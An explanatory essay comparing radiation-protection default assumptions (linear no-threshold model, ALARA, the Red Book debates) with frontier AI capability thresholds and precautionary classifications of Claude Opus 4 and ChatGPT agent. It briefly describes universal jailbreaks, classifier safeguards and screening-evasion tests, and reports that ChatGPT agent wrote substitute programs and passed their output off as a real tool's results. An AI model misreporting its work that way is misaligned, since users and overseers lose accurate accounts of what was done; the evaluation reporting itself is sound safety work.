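# Conservative default assumptions in radiation protection as a precedent for AI risk tolerance

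## Radiation limits and AI safety thresholds

Radiation protection aims to keep people safe from ionising radiation, such as x-rays, gamma rays and alpha particles, which has enough energy to knock electrons off atoms and so damage living cells. Large doses cause injury and cancer. The effect of small doses is much less clear, because any cancers they cause are hard to distinguish from the far greater number that people develop anyway. For decades, regulators have therefore based their rules on a cautious assumption. Such an assumption is usually called a default option, or default. An agency uses it when the evidence doesn't settle which plausible model is right, and keeps it until new evidence justifies a departure.

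Companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) must decide what to build and release, even though they cannot yet reliably estimate the chance that one of their systems will contribute to a catastrophe, such as an attack with a biological weapon. Radiation regulators have long made decisions under similar uncertainty, so their record is a possible precedent, good or bad.

### Dose and its units

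The simplest measure is absorbed dose, the energy that radiation deposits in each kilogram of tissue. Its unit is the gray (Gy), one joule per kilogram. Some kinds of radiation can do far more damage per joule than others, so regulators multiply the absorbed dose by a quality factor. In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart A—General Provisions* (1991) sets this factor at 1 for x-rays, gamma rays and beta particles, 10 for neutrons of unknown energy and 20 for alpha particles. The product is a dose in sieverts (Sv). Americans still often use an older unit, the rem. One sievert is 100 rem, and 1 millisievert (mSv) is 100 millirem (mrem).

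A further step makes doses to different parts of the body comparable. Each organ has a weight, such as 0.12 for the lungs or 0.03 for the thyroid, equal to its share of the total risk of cancer and hereditary disease when radiation strikes the whole body evenly. If someone breathes in dust that emits alpha particles and their lungs absorb 1 milligray, multiplying by 20 gives 20 mSv to the lungs, and multiplying that by 0.12 gives an "effective dose" of 2.4 mSv (240 mrem). The person's risk of later harm is about the same as from 2.4 mSv spread evenly over the whole body. The main legal limits apply to effective dose.

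Seel and Stein's *How to Regulate Radiation Exposure* puts the average American's dose from natural sources at 3.1 mSv (310 mrem) a year. About two thirds of that comes from radon, a gas that seeps into houses from the ground, and levels can vary greatly from house to house.

### Injuries with a threshold and cancers by chance

A very high dose of radiation can kill enough cells in a tissue to make it fail. The skin burns, for example, or the lens of the eye clouds over. Below a certain dose, too few cells die for the damage to show, and above it the injury gets worse as the dose rises. Specialists call these effects deterministic effects or tissue reactions. The standard account is in *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (2007), the latest full edition of the ICRP's advice, on which nearly all national radiation rules draw. The ICRP judges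 that no tissue loses function in a clinically relevant way at absorbed doses up to about 100 milligray, whether the dose comes all at once or in yearly instalments.

Cancer, by contrast, can start from DNA damage in a single cell, and whether that damage leads to a tumour is largely a matter of chance. A higher dose makes cancer more likely but not more severe. Effects of this kind are called "stochastic". They also include hereditary disease, which researchers have produced in irradiated animals but have never directly observed in the children of irradiated people.

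If an effect has a threshold, a regulator can find it and set a limit far enough below it that nobody is harmed. But when the effect occurs by chance and nobody has found a threshold, setting any limit above zero means accepting some risk.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees civilian nuclear power and radioactive materials, sets limits of both types. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Occupational dose limits for adults* caps a worker's effective dose at 50 mSv (5 rem) a year, with separate caps of 500 mSv (50 rem) for the skin and 150 mSv (15 rem) for the lens of the eye to prevent tissue damage. *Dose limits for individual members of the public* allows everyone else 1 mSv (100 mrem) a year from a licensed operation, not counting natural background or medical treatment. The public limit is about a third of the dose the average American receives from natural sources.

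The two main figures reflect a judgement about acceptable risk, not the point where radiation becomes dangerous. In *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), the NRC says that in 1991 it set the worker limit so that the risk of dying from a job-related cancer would roughly equal the risk of death on the job in industries without radiation. At about that time, the ICRP was moving to a stricter recommendation for workers of 20 mSv (2 rem) a year, averaged over five years, but the NRC kept its limit at 50 mSv a year after looking at its own regulatory experience.

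### The linear no-threshold model

Anyone who wants to know how much risk a dose limit permits needs a rule for turning dose into risk. The linear no-threshold model (LNT) is about the simplest rule available. It is the assumption that cancer risk rises in proportion to radiation dose, with no dose below which the added risk is zero:

**added risk = slope × dose**

The ICRP estimates the added risk at around 5% per sievert. Its more detailed figures for the whole population are 5.5% for cancer and 0.2% for hereditary disease, and for adults alone the total falls to 4.2%. The ICRP weights each cancer by the harm it does, so these are not pure death rates, but they are good enough for a rough calculation.

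A person who receives the full public limit of 1 mSv every year for 70 years accumulates 70 mSv, or 0.07 Sv. At 5% per sievert, that adds a lifetime risk of 0.35%, or about 1 in 290. About 20% of Americans die of solid cancers (cancers other than leukaemia and other blood cancers), so on this assumption the person's risk rises from roughly 20% to roughly 20.35%. Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) gives the NRC's estimate for 0.25 mSv (25 mrem) a year over 70 years as 0.09 extra fatal cancers per 100 people, close to the 0.0875 that the same calculation gives.

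The calculation depends on a good deal of judgement. Much of the evidence for the slope comes from survivors of the atomic bombs dropped on Japan in 1945, whom researchers have followed for decades. The survivors received their doses in an instant, and many of the doses were high. Radiation seems to harm cells less when it arrives slowly, so the ICRP divides the risk by two when it applies the survivors' data to low doses. It calls this factor a "broad whole number judgement". A committee of the US National Research Council, working from similar data, preferred 1.5, which would raise the 0.35% in the example to about 0.47%.

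It is also uncertain whether risk stays proportional to dose at low doses. Among the bomb survivors, cancer risk rises in proportion to dose above about 100 milligray, but below that any effect is hard to distinguish from the ordinary variation in cancer rates. The 70 mSv in the example falls in this uncertain range. To confirm the extra 0.35% directly, researchers would have to compare people who had received the 70 mSv with people who had not. By the usual statistical conventions (a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), they would need about 200,000 people in each group, alike in smoking, diet and everything else that affects cancer risk, and would have to follow all of them until death.

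Other curves can fit the same high-dose data. On a graph of added risk against dose, LNT is a straight line rising from the origin. In a threshold model, the line stays at zero up to some dose and then rises, so if the threshold were above 70 mSv, the person in the example would face no added risk. In a hormesis model, a little radiation protects the body, so the line first dips below zero and the same person might be slightly better off. Seel and Stein mention a less familiar alternative, hypersensitivity, in which low doses do more harm per unit than high ones and the line bulges upward near the start. LNT is therefore not the most pessimistic assumption available.

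The ICRP considers LNT scientifically plausible and a prudent basis for protection, but thinks evidence to verify it beyond doubt is "unlikely to be forthcoming". The NRC adopted LNT in 1991 "as a policy matter" because it lacked convincing evidence of a threshold.

### ALARA, the duty below the limit

If every dose carries some risk, a company that meets the legal limit still leaves some risk in place, and each further cut in dose reduces that risk a little more, so somebody has to decide when to stop cutting. ALARA, short for "as low as reasonably achievable", is the duty to reduce doses below the limit as far as is reasonable. As of summer 2026, it applied to everyone who held an NRC licence. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Radiation protection programs* (1991) requires licensees to use procedures and engineering controls, "to the extent practical", to bring the doses of workers and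 the public down to that level. Under the legal definition, they may consider the state of technology, how the cost of an improvement compares with its benefit to health, wider social considerations, and the public interest in using nuclear energy and radioactive materials.

If a hospital's technicians each receive 10 mSv (1 rem) a year, a fifth of the limit, ALARA favours buying a cheap lead screen that would halve their dose, but probably not rebuilding the wing to achieve the same reduction. The definition gives no number at which the hospital may stop. The US Energy Department, in wording that ORISE (the Oak Ridge Institute for Science and Education) reproduces, described ALARA as "not a dose limit but a process". The NRC similarly explained in 2021 that compliance depends on whether a licensee has taken reasonable measures to track and, where necessary, reduce exposures, not on whether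 it has reached the lowest dose physically possible.

For radioactive emissions to the air, the duty does come with a figure. Many licensees must keep these emissions low enough that the most exposed member of the public is expected to receive no more than 0.1 mSv (10 mrem) a year, a tenth of the public dose limit. A licensee that exceeds this figure must report it and correct the problem.

The ICRP calls keeping doses as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA) "optimisation", and makes it one of three principles. The other two are dose limits and justification, which requires that any decision that changes people's exposure do more good than harm. In July 2026 the NRC proposed removing ALARA from its regulations while keeping the dose limits. *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026) reported in late August that the change was still pending.

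### Frontier AI models and their thresholds

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train these models using very large amounts of data and computing power, and the models can write, program, analyse and carry out long tasks across many subjects. The term has no precise technical definition, and the models it covers change as newer ones overtake them.

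General-purpose AI models are a worry because a model that can help a student understand how viruses spread might also help someone turn one into a weapon. Developers have responded with safety frameworks, which are published policies on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. An early example, the Responsible Scaling Policy of Anthropic (2023), the company behind the Claude models, had gone through eight versions by May 2026. Anthropic writes this policy and can change it, whereas a nuclear operator cannot change its own dose limit.

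Most frameworks are based on capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a described AI ability, such as giving real help in making a biological weapon, that triggers stronger safeguards once the developer's tests show that a model has it. Anthropic's policy has included a threshold for models that could substantially boost the weapons development of a moderately resourced state, and another for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. In 2024, Anthropic's planned safeguards included vetting users who need looser restrictions, automatically filtering what people ask and what the model answers, and strengthening security against theft of the model.

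A risk threshold directly sets how much risk is too much, usually as the probability of a harm of a given size. A hypothetical example is "no more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an accident that kills a thousand people". Aviation regulators use similar limits, such as an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, acknowledges that risk thresholds have the most direct connection to what society cares about. It says developers seldom rely on them because AI, unlike aviation, lacks a long record of well-understood failures and may fail in ways nobody has seen. Some policies use the computing power used in training as a cruder signal, but the Forum regards it as at best a first filter for models that deserve a closer look. The Forum treats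 capability thresholds as a compromise, because capabilities are easier to measure than risk and more closely related to the danger than computing power is.

A dose limit resembles a capability threshold in that both are set on a proxy for the harm people fear. But LNT assigns a risk to every dose, so a regulator who picks a limit of 1 mSv a year can calculate the 0.35% risk that comes with it and judge whether that is acceptable. No comparable formula converts "can automate an entry-level researcher" into a probability of disaster, so a company can set a capability threshold with great care and still be unable to say how much risk it has accepted.

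AI capabilities are also harder to measure than radiation doses, many of which instruments can detect well below the legal limits. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of the thresholds for AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than the company would like. Radiation regulators usually know the dose but have to guess how much the risk rises with it, while AI developers are often unsure both how capable a model is and how much risk its capabilities add. Both groups must decide what to assume about the danger when the evidence cannot settle it, and how much of that danger to accept.

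## How a default assumption fills a gap in the evidence

For statistical reasons, more studies like those of the atomic bomb survivors are unlikely to show whether a dose of a few millisieverts causes any cancer, so regulators need a default assumption.

### Why bigger studies don't settle the question

Suppose that N people each receive a dose D, and that a share p of them would die of cancer anyway. Without radiation, about N × p of them will die of cancer, but chance will push the actual number up or down, typically by about √(N × p × (1 − p)), the standard deviation. If LNT is right and the slope is s, the radiation adds N × s × D deaths. A study will probably detect these only if they are well above the chance variation. Under the usual statistical conventions, they have to be about 2.8 times as large. Setting the extra deaths equal to 2.8 standard deviations and solving for N gives:

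**N = 2.8² × p × (1 − p) / (s × D)²**

Only the dose varies from study to study, so the number of people needed is proportional to 1/dose². With p at 20% and s at 5% per sievert, a study of people who received 1,000 mSv (100 rem) needs about 500 of them. The number rises to 50,000 at 100 mSv (10 rem) and 5 million at 10 mSv (1 rem). At 1 mSv (100 mrem), the yearly limit for members of the public, a study would need 500 million people, more than the population of the United States.

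These figures apply only if researchers already know the exact cancer death rate without radiation. If they have to measure it in a comparison group, chance affects the results in both groups, so each group must be twice as large. That is why the 70 mSv (7 rem) example in the previous section needed about 200,000 people in each group.

Even a large enough study could easily give the wrong answer. Of 5 million people, about a million will die of cancer anyway, and on the LNT assumption a dose of 10 mSv each adds 2,500 deaths, an increase of 0.25%. A slight difference in smoking between the exposed people and everyone else could produce the same excess or hide it, and recruiting more people doesn't remove that kind of error. A study that finds nothing doesn't prove that there is a threshold either, because a study that is too small will usually find nothing even if the risk is real.

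Animal experiments avoid the smoking problem, but they still need very large numbers of subjects to detect small risks. According to the National Academies' *The Nature of Risk Assessment* (1983), by a committee advising the US government, the largest animal study then on record used 24,000 mice, and its designers aimed only to find the dose that raises tumour rates by 1%. Regulators often care about smaller risks, between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. The mouse study at first seemed to show a threshold for bladder tumours, but when analysts plotted the results on a finer scale, tumours increased with dose even at the lowest doses.

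Scientists have to extend the dose-response curve below the doses that experiments can test, and several curves usually fit the data about equally well. For one cancer-causing nitrosamine, scientists used three standard models to estimate the dose that would give cancer to one rat in a million. The estimates ran from 0.03 to 2.7 parts per billion, a 90-fold difference.

In 1972 the physicist Alvin Weinberg, then director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, coined the word "trans-science" for questions like this, which are factual and can be stated precisely but which science can't answer. Low-dose radiation was one of his main examples. He calculated that directly testing whether 1.5 mSv (150 mrem) raises the mutation rate in mice by half a per cent would take about 8 billion mice. This obstacle applies to studies that count cases. Biologists may eventually get round it by working out how irradiated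 cells turn cancerous, but regulators have had to set limits in the meantime.

### The Red Book

The National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), usually called the Red Book, is the standard account of how agencies should proceed in such cases. Congress asked for the study after disputes over saccharin, asbestos, nitrites in food and formaldehyde in home insulation. Some reformers wanted to take risk assessment away from the regulatory agencies to protect the science from politics. The committee concluded that the basic problem was incomplete data, which moving risk assessment out of the agencies wouldn't fix.

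The National Academies' Red Book was mainly about chemicals that might cause cancer, but the problem of judging risk at low doses had come from radiation. Regulators had once set permissible radiation exposures by applying safety factors, much as they did for ordinary poisons. According to the book's second chapter, *Inference Guidelines for Risk Assessment*, evidence for a no-threshold theory of cancer emerged in the 1950s, during the debate over fallout from nuclear weapons tests, and scientists then began to think the theory might also hold for chemicals.

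The committee defined risk assessment as describing the harm that a hazard may do to people's health, and risk management as deciding what to do about it. An assessor asks whether a substance can cause cancer, how the risk changes with dose, and how much of it people take in, and then combines the answers. At many points the data are insufficient. For example, they may not show whether benign tumours should count as evidence, whether rats or mice should stand in for people if rats are more sensitive, or what happens below the lowest dose tested. The committee listed 25 such points that arise when deciding whether a substance is hazardous, and 13 when relating dose to risk. It called the scientifically plausible answers at each point "inference options", and the one that an agency prefers as a matter of policy the default option.

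The committee preferred written guidelines to having an agency make these choices afresh for every substance. The guidelines would be uniform across the government, except on how to measure exposure. Companies would then know in advance how agencies would interpret their test results, and agencies wouldn't have to repeat the same arguments. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, had completed only seven rulemakings on cancer-causing substances in nine years, and blamed this partly on having to reargue basic scientific questions each time.

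Guidelines also make it harder to rig the result. Without them, an assessor can pick cautious assumptions for a chemical the agency wants to restrict and lenient ones for a chemical it would rather leave alone. The National Academies committee warned that if people see economic or political considerations affecting the choice of assumptions, the assessment can lose credibility and the decision based on it can lose legitimacy. Separating risk assessment from risk management was meant to prevent this. The same agency could do both jobs as long as staff kept them distinct and settled the assumptions beforehand.

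But the separation could never be complete. The American Industrial Health Council, an industry group, wanted scientists to give their best estimate of the real risk and leave any caution to the regulators. The committee replied that a risk assessment always includes some policy. An assessor who wanted to avoid it would have to report every plausible option at each of perhaps 40 points in the assessment. Just two options at each point would produce about a trillion combinations, and the range of estimates would be too wide to be useful. The regulator would then pick a figure from the range for reasons that nobody had written down.

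The committee therefore accepted that choosing a default is partly a policy decision. It called such choices "risk assessment policy" to distinguish them from decisions about cost or acceptable risk. It wanted guidelines to state which parts were science and which were policy, and it wanted public officials to take responsibility for the policy.

### Who has to prove what

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) followed much of this advice. In its 1986 guidelines, it told assessors to treat cancer risk at low doses as proportional to dose unless they had adequate information to the contrary. A second National Research Council committee, which reviewed the EPA's methods in 1994, pointed out in the National Academies' *Strategies for Improving Risk Assessment* that such a default places the burden of persuasion on anyone who wants to use a different model.

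When evidence is this hard to get, the side with the burden of proof will usually lose, so the same evidence can lead to opposite outcomes under different defaults. If the default is LNT, a company that believes there is a threshold has to demonstrate it. If the default were a threshold at 100 mSv, the neighbours of a leaking plant who had each received 10 mSv would have to demonstrate that the radiation had harmed them, which by the formula above would take 5 million people.

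When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted the linear no-threshold (LNT) model in its 1991 radiation rules, it wrote that it is generally impossible to determine whether very low doses increase disease, particularly the doses that the public receives from licensed sites. Without convincing evidence of a threshold, or of a benefit from low doses, the NRC considered LNT appropriate for setting standards.

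The sample-size calculation supports the scientific claim that nobody can determine the effect of low doses. But that claim doesn't imply that a threshold needs convincing evidence and the linear no-threshold (LNT) model doesn't. The NRC could have demanded convincing evidence of harm at low doses and found that missing too. Both alternatives it mentioned would have lowered the estimated risk, and it did not ask for proof that low doses are no worse than LNT implies.

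The 1994 National Academies committee explained the EPA's similar default for chemicals more fully, and separated the scientific grounds for it from the policy ground. The scientific grounds were that the linear model has substantial support in data and biological theory, that no rival has enough support to displace it for most cancer-causing chemicals, and that it gives higher risk estimates than most plausible rivals. The policy ground was that an agency unsure which model is right should choose a cautious one. The NRC's reasoning also depends on that policy choice, as the agency acknowledged when it adopted LNT "as a policy matter".

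### How cautious a default should be

The 1994 committee thought the EPA was right to use defaults but needed principles for choosing them and for deciding when to drop them, because otherwise officials could abandon a default whenever it became inconvenient. Its members could not agree on what the principles should be. Some favoured plausible models that are unlikely to underestimate the risk badly, while others wanted the EPA to aim for the estimate most likely to be true.

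The committee's members couldn't even agree on whether to make a recommendation. Many felt that advice from a scientific committee would make a choice between values look like a scientific finding. Others answered that declining to give advice was also a policy choice. In the end, the committee printed two opposing essays by its members.

In the National Academies' *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, Adam Finkel proposed that the EPA first find out which models knowledgeable scientists consider plausible, and then adopt the one that tends to give the highest risk estimates. He compared this to catching a plane. A traveller who doesn't know whether she will face a 20-minute queue or no queue won't plan for the average, because arriving ten minutes late is far worse for her than arriving ten minutes early. Finkel thought the public felt the same way about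 health, and would rather spend some money unnecessarily than lose lives unnecessarily.

Finkel also argued mathematically that an estimate that looks very cautious may be close to neutral. A risk can't be lower than zero, but it can be many times higher than the best guess, and these high possibilities pull up the average. If the middle estimate is X and the uncertainty is a factor of ten in either direction, the average is about 14X, not far below the 90th percentile of 19X. A regulator who cared equally about overestimating and underestimating the risk would want to use the average.

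Finkel's last main argument was about incentives. He believed that far more research money had gone into testing whether risks are lower than assumed than into testing whether they are higher. If so, researchers will probably correct an agency's initial estimate sooner if it is too high than if it is too low.

Roger McClellan and Warner North replied to Finkel in the National Academies' *Making Full Use of Scientific Information in Risk Assessment*. They accepted choosing cautious defaults initially but objected to using caution as the test for replacing them. As they read Finkel's proposal, a new model that gave a lower risk could replace the default only once scientists no longer considered the default plausible at all. They thought this standard was so strict that it would discourage research and keep risk estimates at their starting level.

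The main example was formaldehyde, which causes nasal cancer in rats at high concentrations. A straight line drawn down from the tumour rate at the highest concentration predicted 15 tumours among the rats that breathed 2 parts per million, but none developed. Under the default assumptions, the upper estimate of a person's lifetime cancer risk from constantly breathing 1 part per million was 1.6%. When assessors used measurements of how much formaldehyde reached the DNA in rats' noses, the estimate fell to 0.28%. Similar measurements in monkeys, which breathe more like people, lowered it to 0.033%, almost 50 times lower than the default estimate.

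McClellan and North also wanted risk managers to see the whole range of possibilities and to add any extra caution themselves, openly. They answered Finkel with his own example of a traveller. They said she would probably prefer to hear that the drive normally takes 30 minutes, that there is a 20% chance of a delay of 10 to 30 minutes, and that the chance of it taking more than an hour is under 5%. She can then decide how much time to allow.

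Finkel's principle seems reasonable where experiments can eventually show that a default is wrong. The rat experiments showed that a straight line failed at doses where scientists could count tumours, but counting tumours can't show this for low-dose radiation. Under his principle, LNT would stay in place until most scientists were persuaded that it was implausible, even if most already thought a threshold more likely. Finkel conceded that his emphasis on consensus would slow the adoption of less cautious models, and that cautious estimates can mislead an agency trying to rank risks.

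McClellan and North's approach is hard to apply to radiation too. Anyone can estimate the chance of a traffic delay from past journeys, but there is no similar record of how often the linear no-threshold (LNT) model has been right. The National Academies committee noted that any probability assigned to a competing model is likely to be subjective, and that eliciting such probabilities was "essentially untried" in regulation.

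Under LNT, the person from the previous section who receives 70 mSv over a lifetime has an added risk of 0.35%. If experts gave even odds to LNT and to a threshold above 70 mSv, the weighted average risk would be 0.175%, or about 1 in 570. If they were 90% sure of the threshold, it would be 0.035%, or about 1 in 2,900. Serious doubt about LNT therefore only halves the average, and experts would have to be close to certain of the threshold to make it very small. Both essays reject reporting such an average alone, since under these two theories the true risk is either 0.35% or zero. But the average does suggest that a regulator could seriously doubt LNT and still have reason to limit small doses.

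### When to depart from a default

As of 1994, the EPA set a default aside when knowledgeable scientists broadly agreed that the evidence justified it, but the agency had never written down how much evidence was required. The National Academies committee described several cases and listed dioxin among the few in which the EPA itself had begun to revise a cancer assessment because of new science.

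The EPA departed from its default assumption for unleaded petrol and several other substances that give male rats kidney tumours. The evidence suggested that these substances bind to a protein that builds up in male rats' kidneys and damages them. Scientists hadn't found detectable amounts of this protein in humans. The EPA set out precise conditions for recognising such tumours, outside scientific advisers endorsed these conditions, and the agency stopped counting those tumours as evidence of a danger to people. Some scientists likewise argued that a special mechanism explained the liver tumours in mice exposed to the solvent trichloroethylene, but the advisers judged this mechanism "plausible but unproven", and the EPA kept the default.

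Even the successful case left some doubt. Other researchers suggested that the protein might simply carry toxic chemicals to the kidney, in which case a different protein could do the same in humans.

An agency can also make its written criteria so strict that hardly anyone can meet them. OSHA's 1980 rules assumed that a substance causing benign tumours in animals was a cancer hazard. To rebut that assumption, a company needed data from at least two well-conducted lifetime studies in each of two mammal species, or equivalent evidence from more species, and had to let OSHA inspect the tissue slides. A group of federal agencies addressing the same question asked only for "definitive evidence" and did not say what would qualify. OSHA's rules were more predictable, but the National Academies committee reported that they had taken three years and a record of more than 250,000 pages to produce,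 and that nobody had yet applied them.

By 2009 the EPA had moved away from defaults, and its policy was to examine all the relevant data first and use a default only if the data proved unusable. A third National Research Council committee criticised this policy in the National Academy of Sciences' *Science and Decisions*. It warned that assessors might have to work through thousands of papers for a single chemical and that opponents could reopen settled assumptions each time, which would in effect leave no defaults. One member added that setting data against defaults makes little sense because many defaults already rest on a great deal of data.

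The 2009 committee proposed that the EPA replace a default only when the alternative is "clearly superior", meaning clearly more plausible than the default. It also proposed that the agency calculate how much the change would alter the estimated risk. The test is demanding, but unlike Finkel's, it doesn't depend on whether the new model is cautious. A much better supported model could replace the default even if scientists still thought the default was barely possible.

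The committee also pointed out that agencies often rely on defaults without noticing. When nobody has studied a chemical properly, for example, the EPA usually treats it as if it posed no cancer risk worth regulating. The committee called such unstated assumptions "missing defaults", and they can be far from cautious.

James Wilson, an analyst at the research institute Resources for the Future, argued in *Default and Inference Options* (1998) that the two sides in 1994 were describing different tools. He reserved the term "inference option" for a scientist's best estimate of something unknown, which an analyst should start from and adjust freely as even limited information comes in. A "default option", in his sense, is an instruction that senior officials give to staff who make many similar decisions, often yes or no. It can lean towards caution if the policy does, and staff should need strong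 evidence to depart from it, because otherwise they might quietly replace their superiors' policy with their own. Wilson presented this account of delegation as a hypothesis with some support.

His distinction fits radiation fairly well. A licensing official who checks whether a hospital's shielding is adequate needs a fixed rule, and shouldn't reconsider the biology of low doses for every hospital. A scientist estimating how many cancers an accident caused can also start from LNT, but should adjust it for whatever she can learn about how fast people received their doses and how old they were.

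The NRC would still need a way to decide when to change the fixed rule itself, which is harder for radiation than for chemicals. The EPA can depart from its linear default for formaldehyde and keep it for everything else. But the NRC uses LNT for ionising radiation in general, so a departure would come close to abandoning the default. The "clearly superior" test would not help much, because LNT and a model with a low threshold fit the high-dose data about equally well. Whichever of them the NRC had adopted in 1991 would have been hard to replace.

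## Treating an AI model as dangerous when tests cannot rule it out

The closest thing to a default in frontier AI is precautionary classification. If a developer can't show that a model is below a capability threshold, it treats the model as if it had crossed the threshold and applies the matching safeguards. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company would "act as though the model has surpassed" a threshold if it could not show that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic added in a footnote that this might go on for "a substantial period", during which models would not be demonstrably close to the threshold but the company still couldn't rule out the risk to its own satisfaction.

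### How a developer classifies a model

Anthropic's 2025 process began with a threat model, which described who might attack, how, and which skill they lacked that an AI model might supply. The most important threshold was whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company concentrated on the biological weapons that could cause the most harm, such as those that could start a pandemic.

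Testing this ability directly would mean letting novices try to build a weapon, so testers use proxies instead, such as virology questions or DNA design tasks. They usually test a version of the model without its safety training, since an attacker might find a way around that training. Most of Anthropic's tests were "rule-out" tests, in which a low enough score shows that the model is below the threshold. "Rule-in" tests are harder and aim to show that a model has crossed it.

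A human uplift study gives one group of people the model and another group only ordinary resources, then compares their results. Biosecurity specialists also question the model for days and write up their judgement, usually without a pass mark. Finally, staff estimate how much the scores might improve before the next round of tests. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decided whether this evidence showed that the model was far enough below the threshold. If it didn't, the company had to strengthen its safeguards and check that the model was still well below the next threshold.

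### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards that it had not applied to any earlier model. Developers publish a system card with each major model, describing how they tested it. In the card for Opus 4, Anthropic reported these results, among others, for biological weapons:

| Test | How Anthropic read the scores | Claude Opus 4 |
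|---|---|---|
| Novices plan how to acquire a weapon | Up to 2.8 times the control group's score is acceptable; 5 times is a significant added risk | 2.53 times |
| First long virology task | Below 50% rules the threshold out; above 80% points to it | 83% |
| Second long virology task | Same as above | 72% |
| Questions on biological weapons | Concern if it matches or beats experts on more than 80% | 17 of 33 |
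| Virology questions with images | Concern at the experts' average of 22.1% | Above it, like the previous model |
| Designing DNA that evades screening | Concern if the DNA both works and escapes detection | Managed one or the other, never both |

In the planning trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the results. The control group averaged 25% and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%. Every participant made at least one critical error. The ratio between the two groups' scores, 2.53, was below Anthropic's threshold, but the company thought it was too close to the threshold to rule out ASL-3.

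The trial was too small to support much more than that. Anthropic gave each average a margin of 13 percentage points in either direction. If the true averages were 38% for the control group and 50% for the other group, the ratio would be only 1.3. At the opposite ends of the margins, it would be 6.3. The trial also had little chance of showing that the model was dangerous. Because the control group averaged 25%, even perfect plans from the other group would have given a ratio of 4, below the 5 that Anthropic associated with significant added risk.

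After questioning the model for three days, Deloitte's specialists reported that it substantially increased risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but also that it made errors that would have stopped many attackers. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic said the company wasn't certain the model posed a severe risk but hadn't ruled it out.

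Anthropic had reasons for the decision besides the test results. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that after releasing its previous model, the company had already decided to put stronger safeguards on its next most advanced one, even if it had not yet found them necessary. It wanted to have the safeguards ready before it needed them and to start learning from their faults.

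The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, which are separate AI models that read users' requests and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of harmful information. Anthropic designed them mainly against universal jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing requests that reliably get past a model's defences. It paid outside researchers to report such jailbreaks and let vetted organisations apply for exemptions from some of the blocking. To stop thieves copying the model, Anthropic used more than 100 security controls. One limits how fast data can leave its systems, so a file as large as a frontier model would take a long time to steal.

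Anthropic applied less caution to chemical weapons than to biological weapons, though the same threshold covered both. It ran no chemical weapons tests of its own, relying on analysis by the British and American governments' AI institutes. The classifiers at first covered only biological weapons, so only the older safeguards applied to chemical weapons. This is a little like the "missing defaults" that the National Research Council found at the EPA, where a lack of testing led in practice to lighter treatment.

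### ChatGPT agent

Two months later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out tasks for a user. OpenAI's framework has a "High" level and, above it, a "Critical" one. In biology, a model reaches High if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. According to Fortune (2025), ChatGPT agent was the first product the company put at that level.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could give such help. OpenAI's earlier models had been close to the High threshold, and ChatGPT agent was slightly better. OpenAI reasoned that several small improvements could together take a model across the threshold, even though each might look minor on its own.

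The test results were mixed. When asked to find mistakes in laboratory procedures, the model did better than OpenAI's earlier models but worse than the median expert, who scored 42%. On questions about practical know-how that is rarely written down, it beat the 80th-percentile score among researchers with PhDs, which was 63%, but did not beat the experts' consensus score of 80%. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave it ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature. It answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier model o3. But when it couldn't install a biological design tool, it wrote substitute programs and presented their output as the tool's results.

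Seven outside experts then spent three to five hours each with a version that had no safety training. They thought the real danger was an inventive novice who was willing to keep trying. Even so, the model's mistakes could waste months of work and thousands of dollars for people with some experience.

OpenAI also ran a study with novices, but it couldn't settle the classification. Participants answered questions about making anthrax and abrin, a plant toxin. With ChatGPT agent, the average score rose from 44.7% to 50.5% for abrin and fell from 37.8% to 36.9% for anthrax. The study was designed to detect only a large effect, and participants used the product with its safeguards on. It therefore tested what novices could get from the finished product and provides little evidence about what the model could do without safeguards.

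By treating the model as High, OpenAI committed to safeguards on all of the model's traffic. OpenAI trained the model to refuse help with weapons and to avoid giving detailed, usable advice on biology that could be used for either medicine or an attack. One automated monitor flagged conversations about biology, and a second, slower one checked whether an answer was safe to show. Staff could ban users and, in extreme cases, report them to the police. During testing, the UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions, and OpenAI patched them before release.

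### Classifications in 2026

OpenAI used the same precautionary wording in its GPT-5 system card. In July 2026, it treated all three models in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) as High in biology and chemistry. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that OpenAI rated both models it released on 17 November High in biology and chemistry and Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI also rated Astra, the stronger model, High in AI self-improvement.

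The cybersecurity rating also began as a precaution. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company decided during development that the model "might" reach the Critical threshold. It tightened security and paused work that did not comply. By the time it released Astra in September, it had concluded that the model did meet the threshold.

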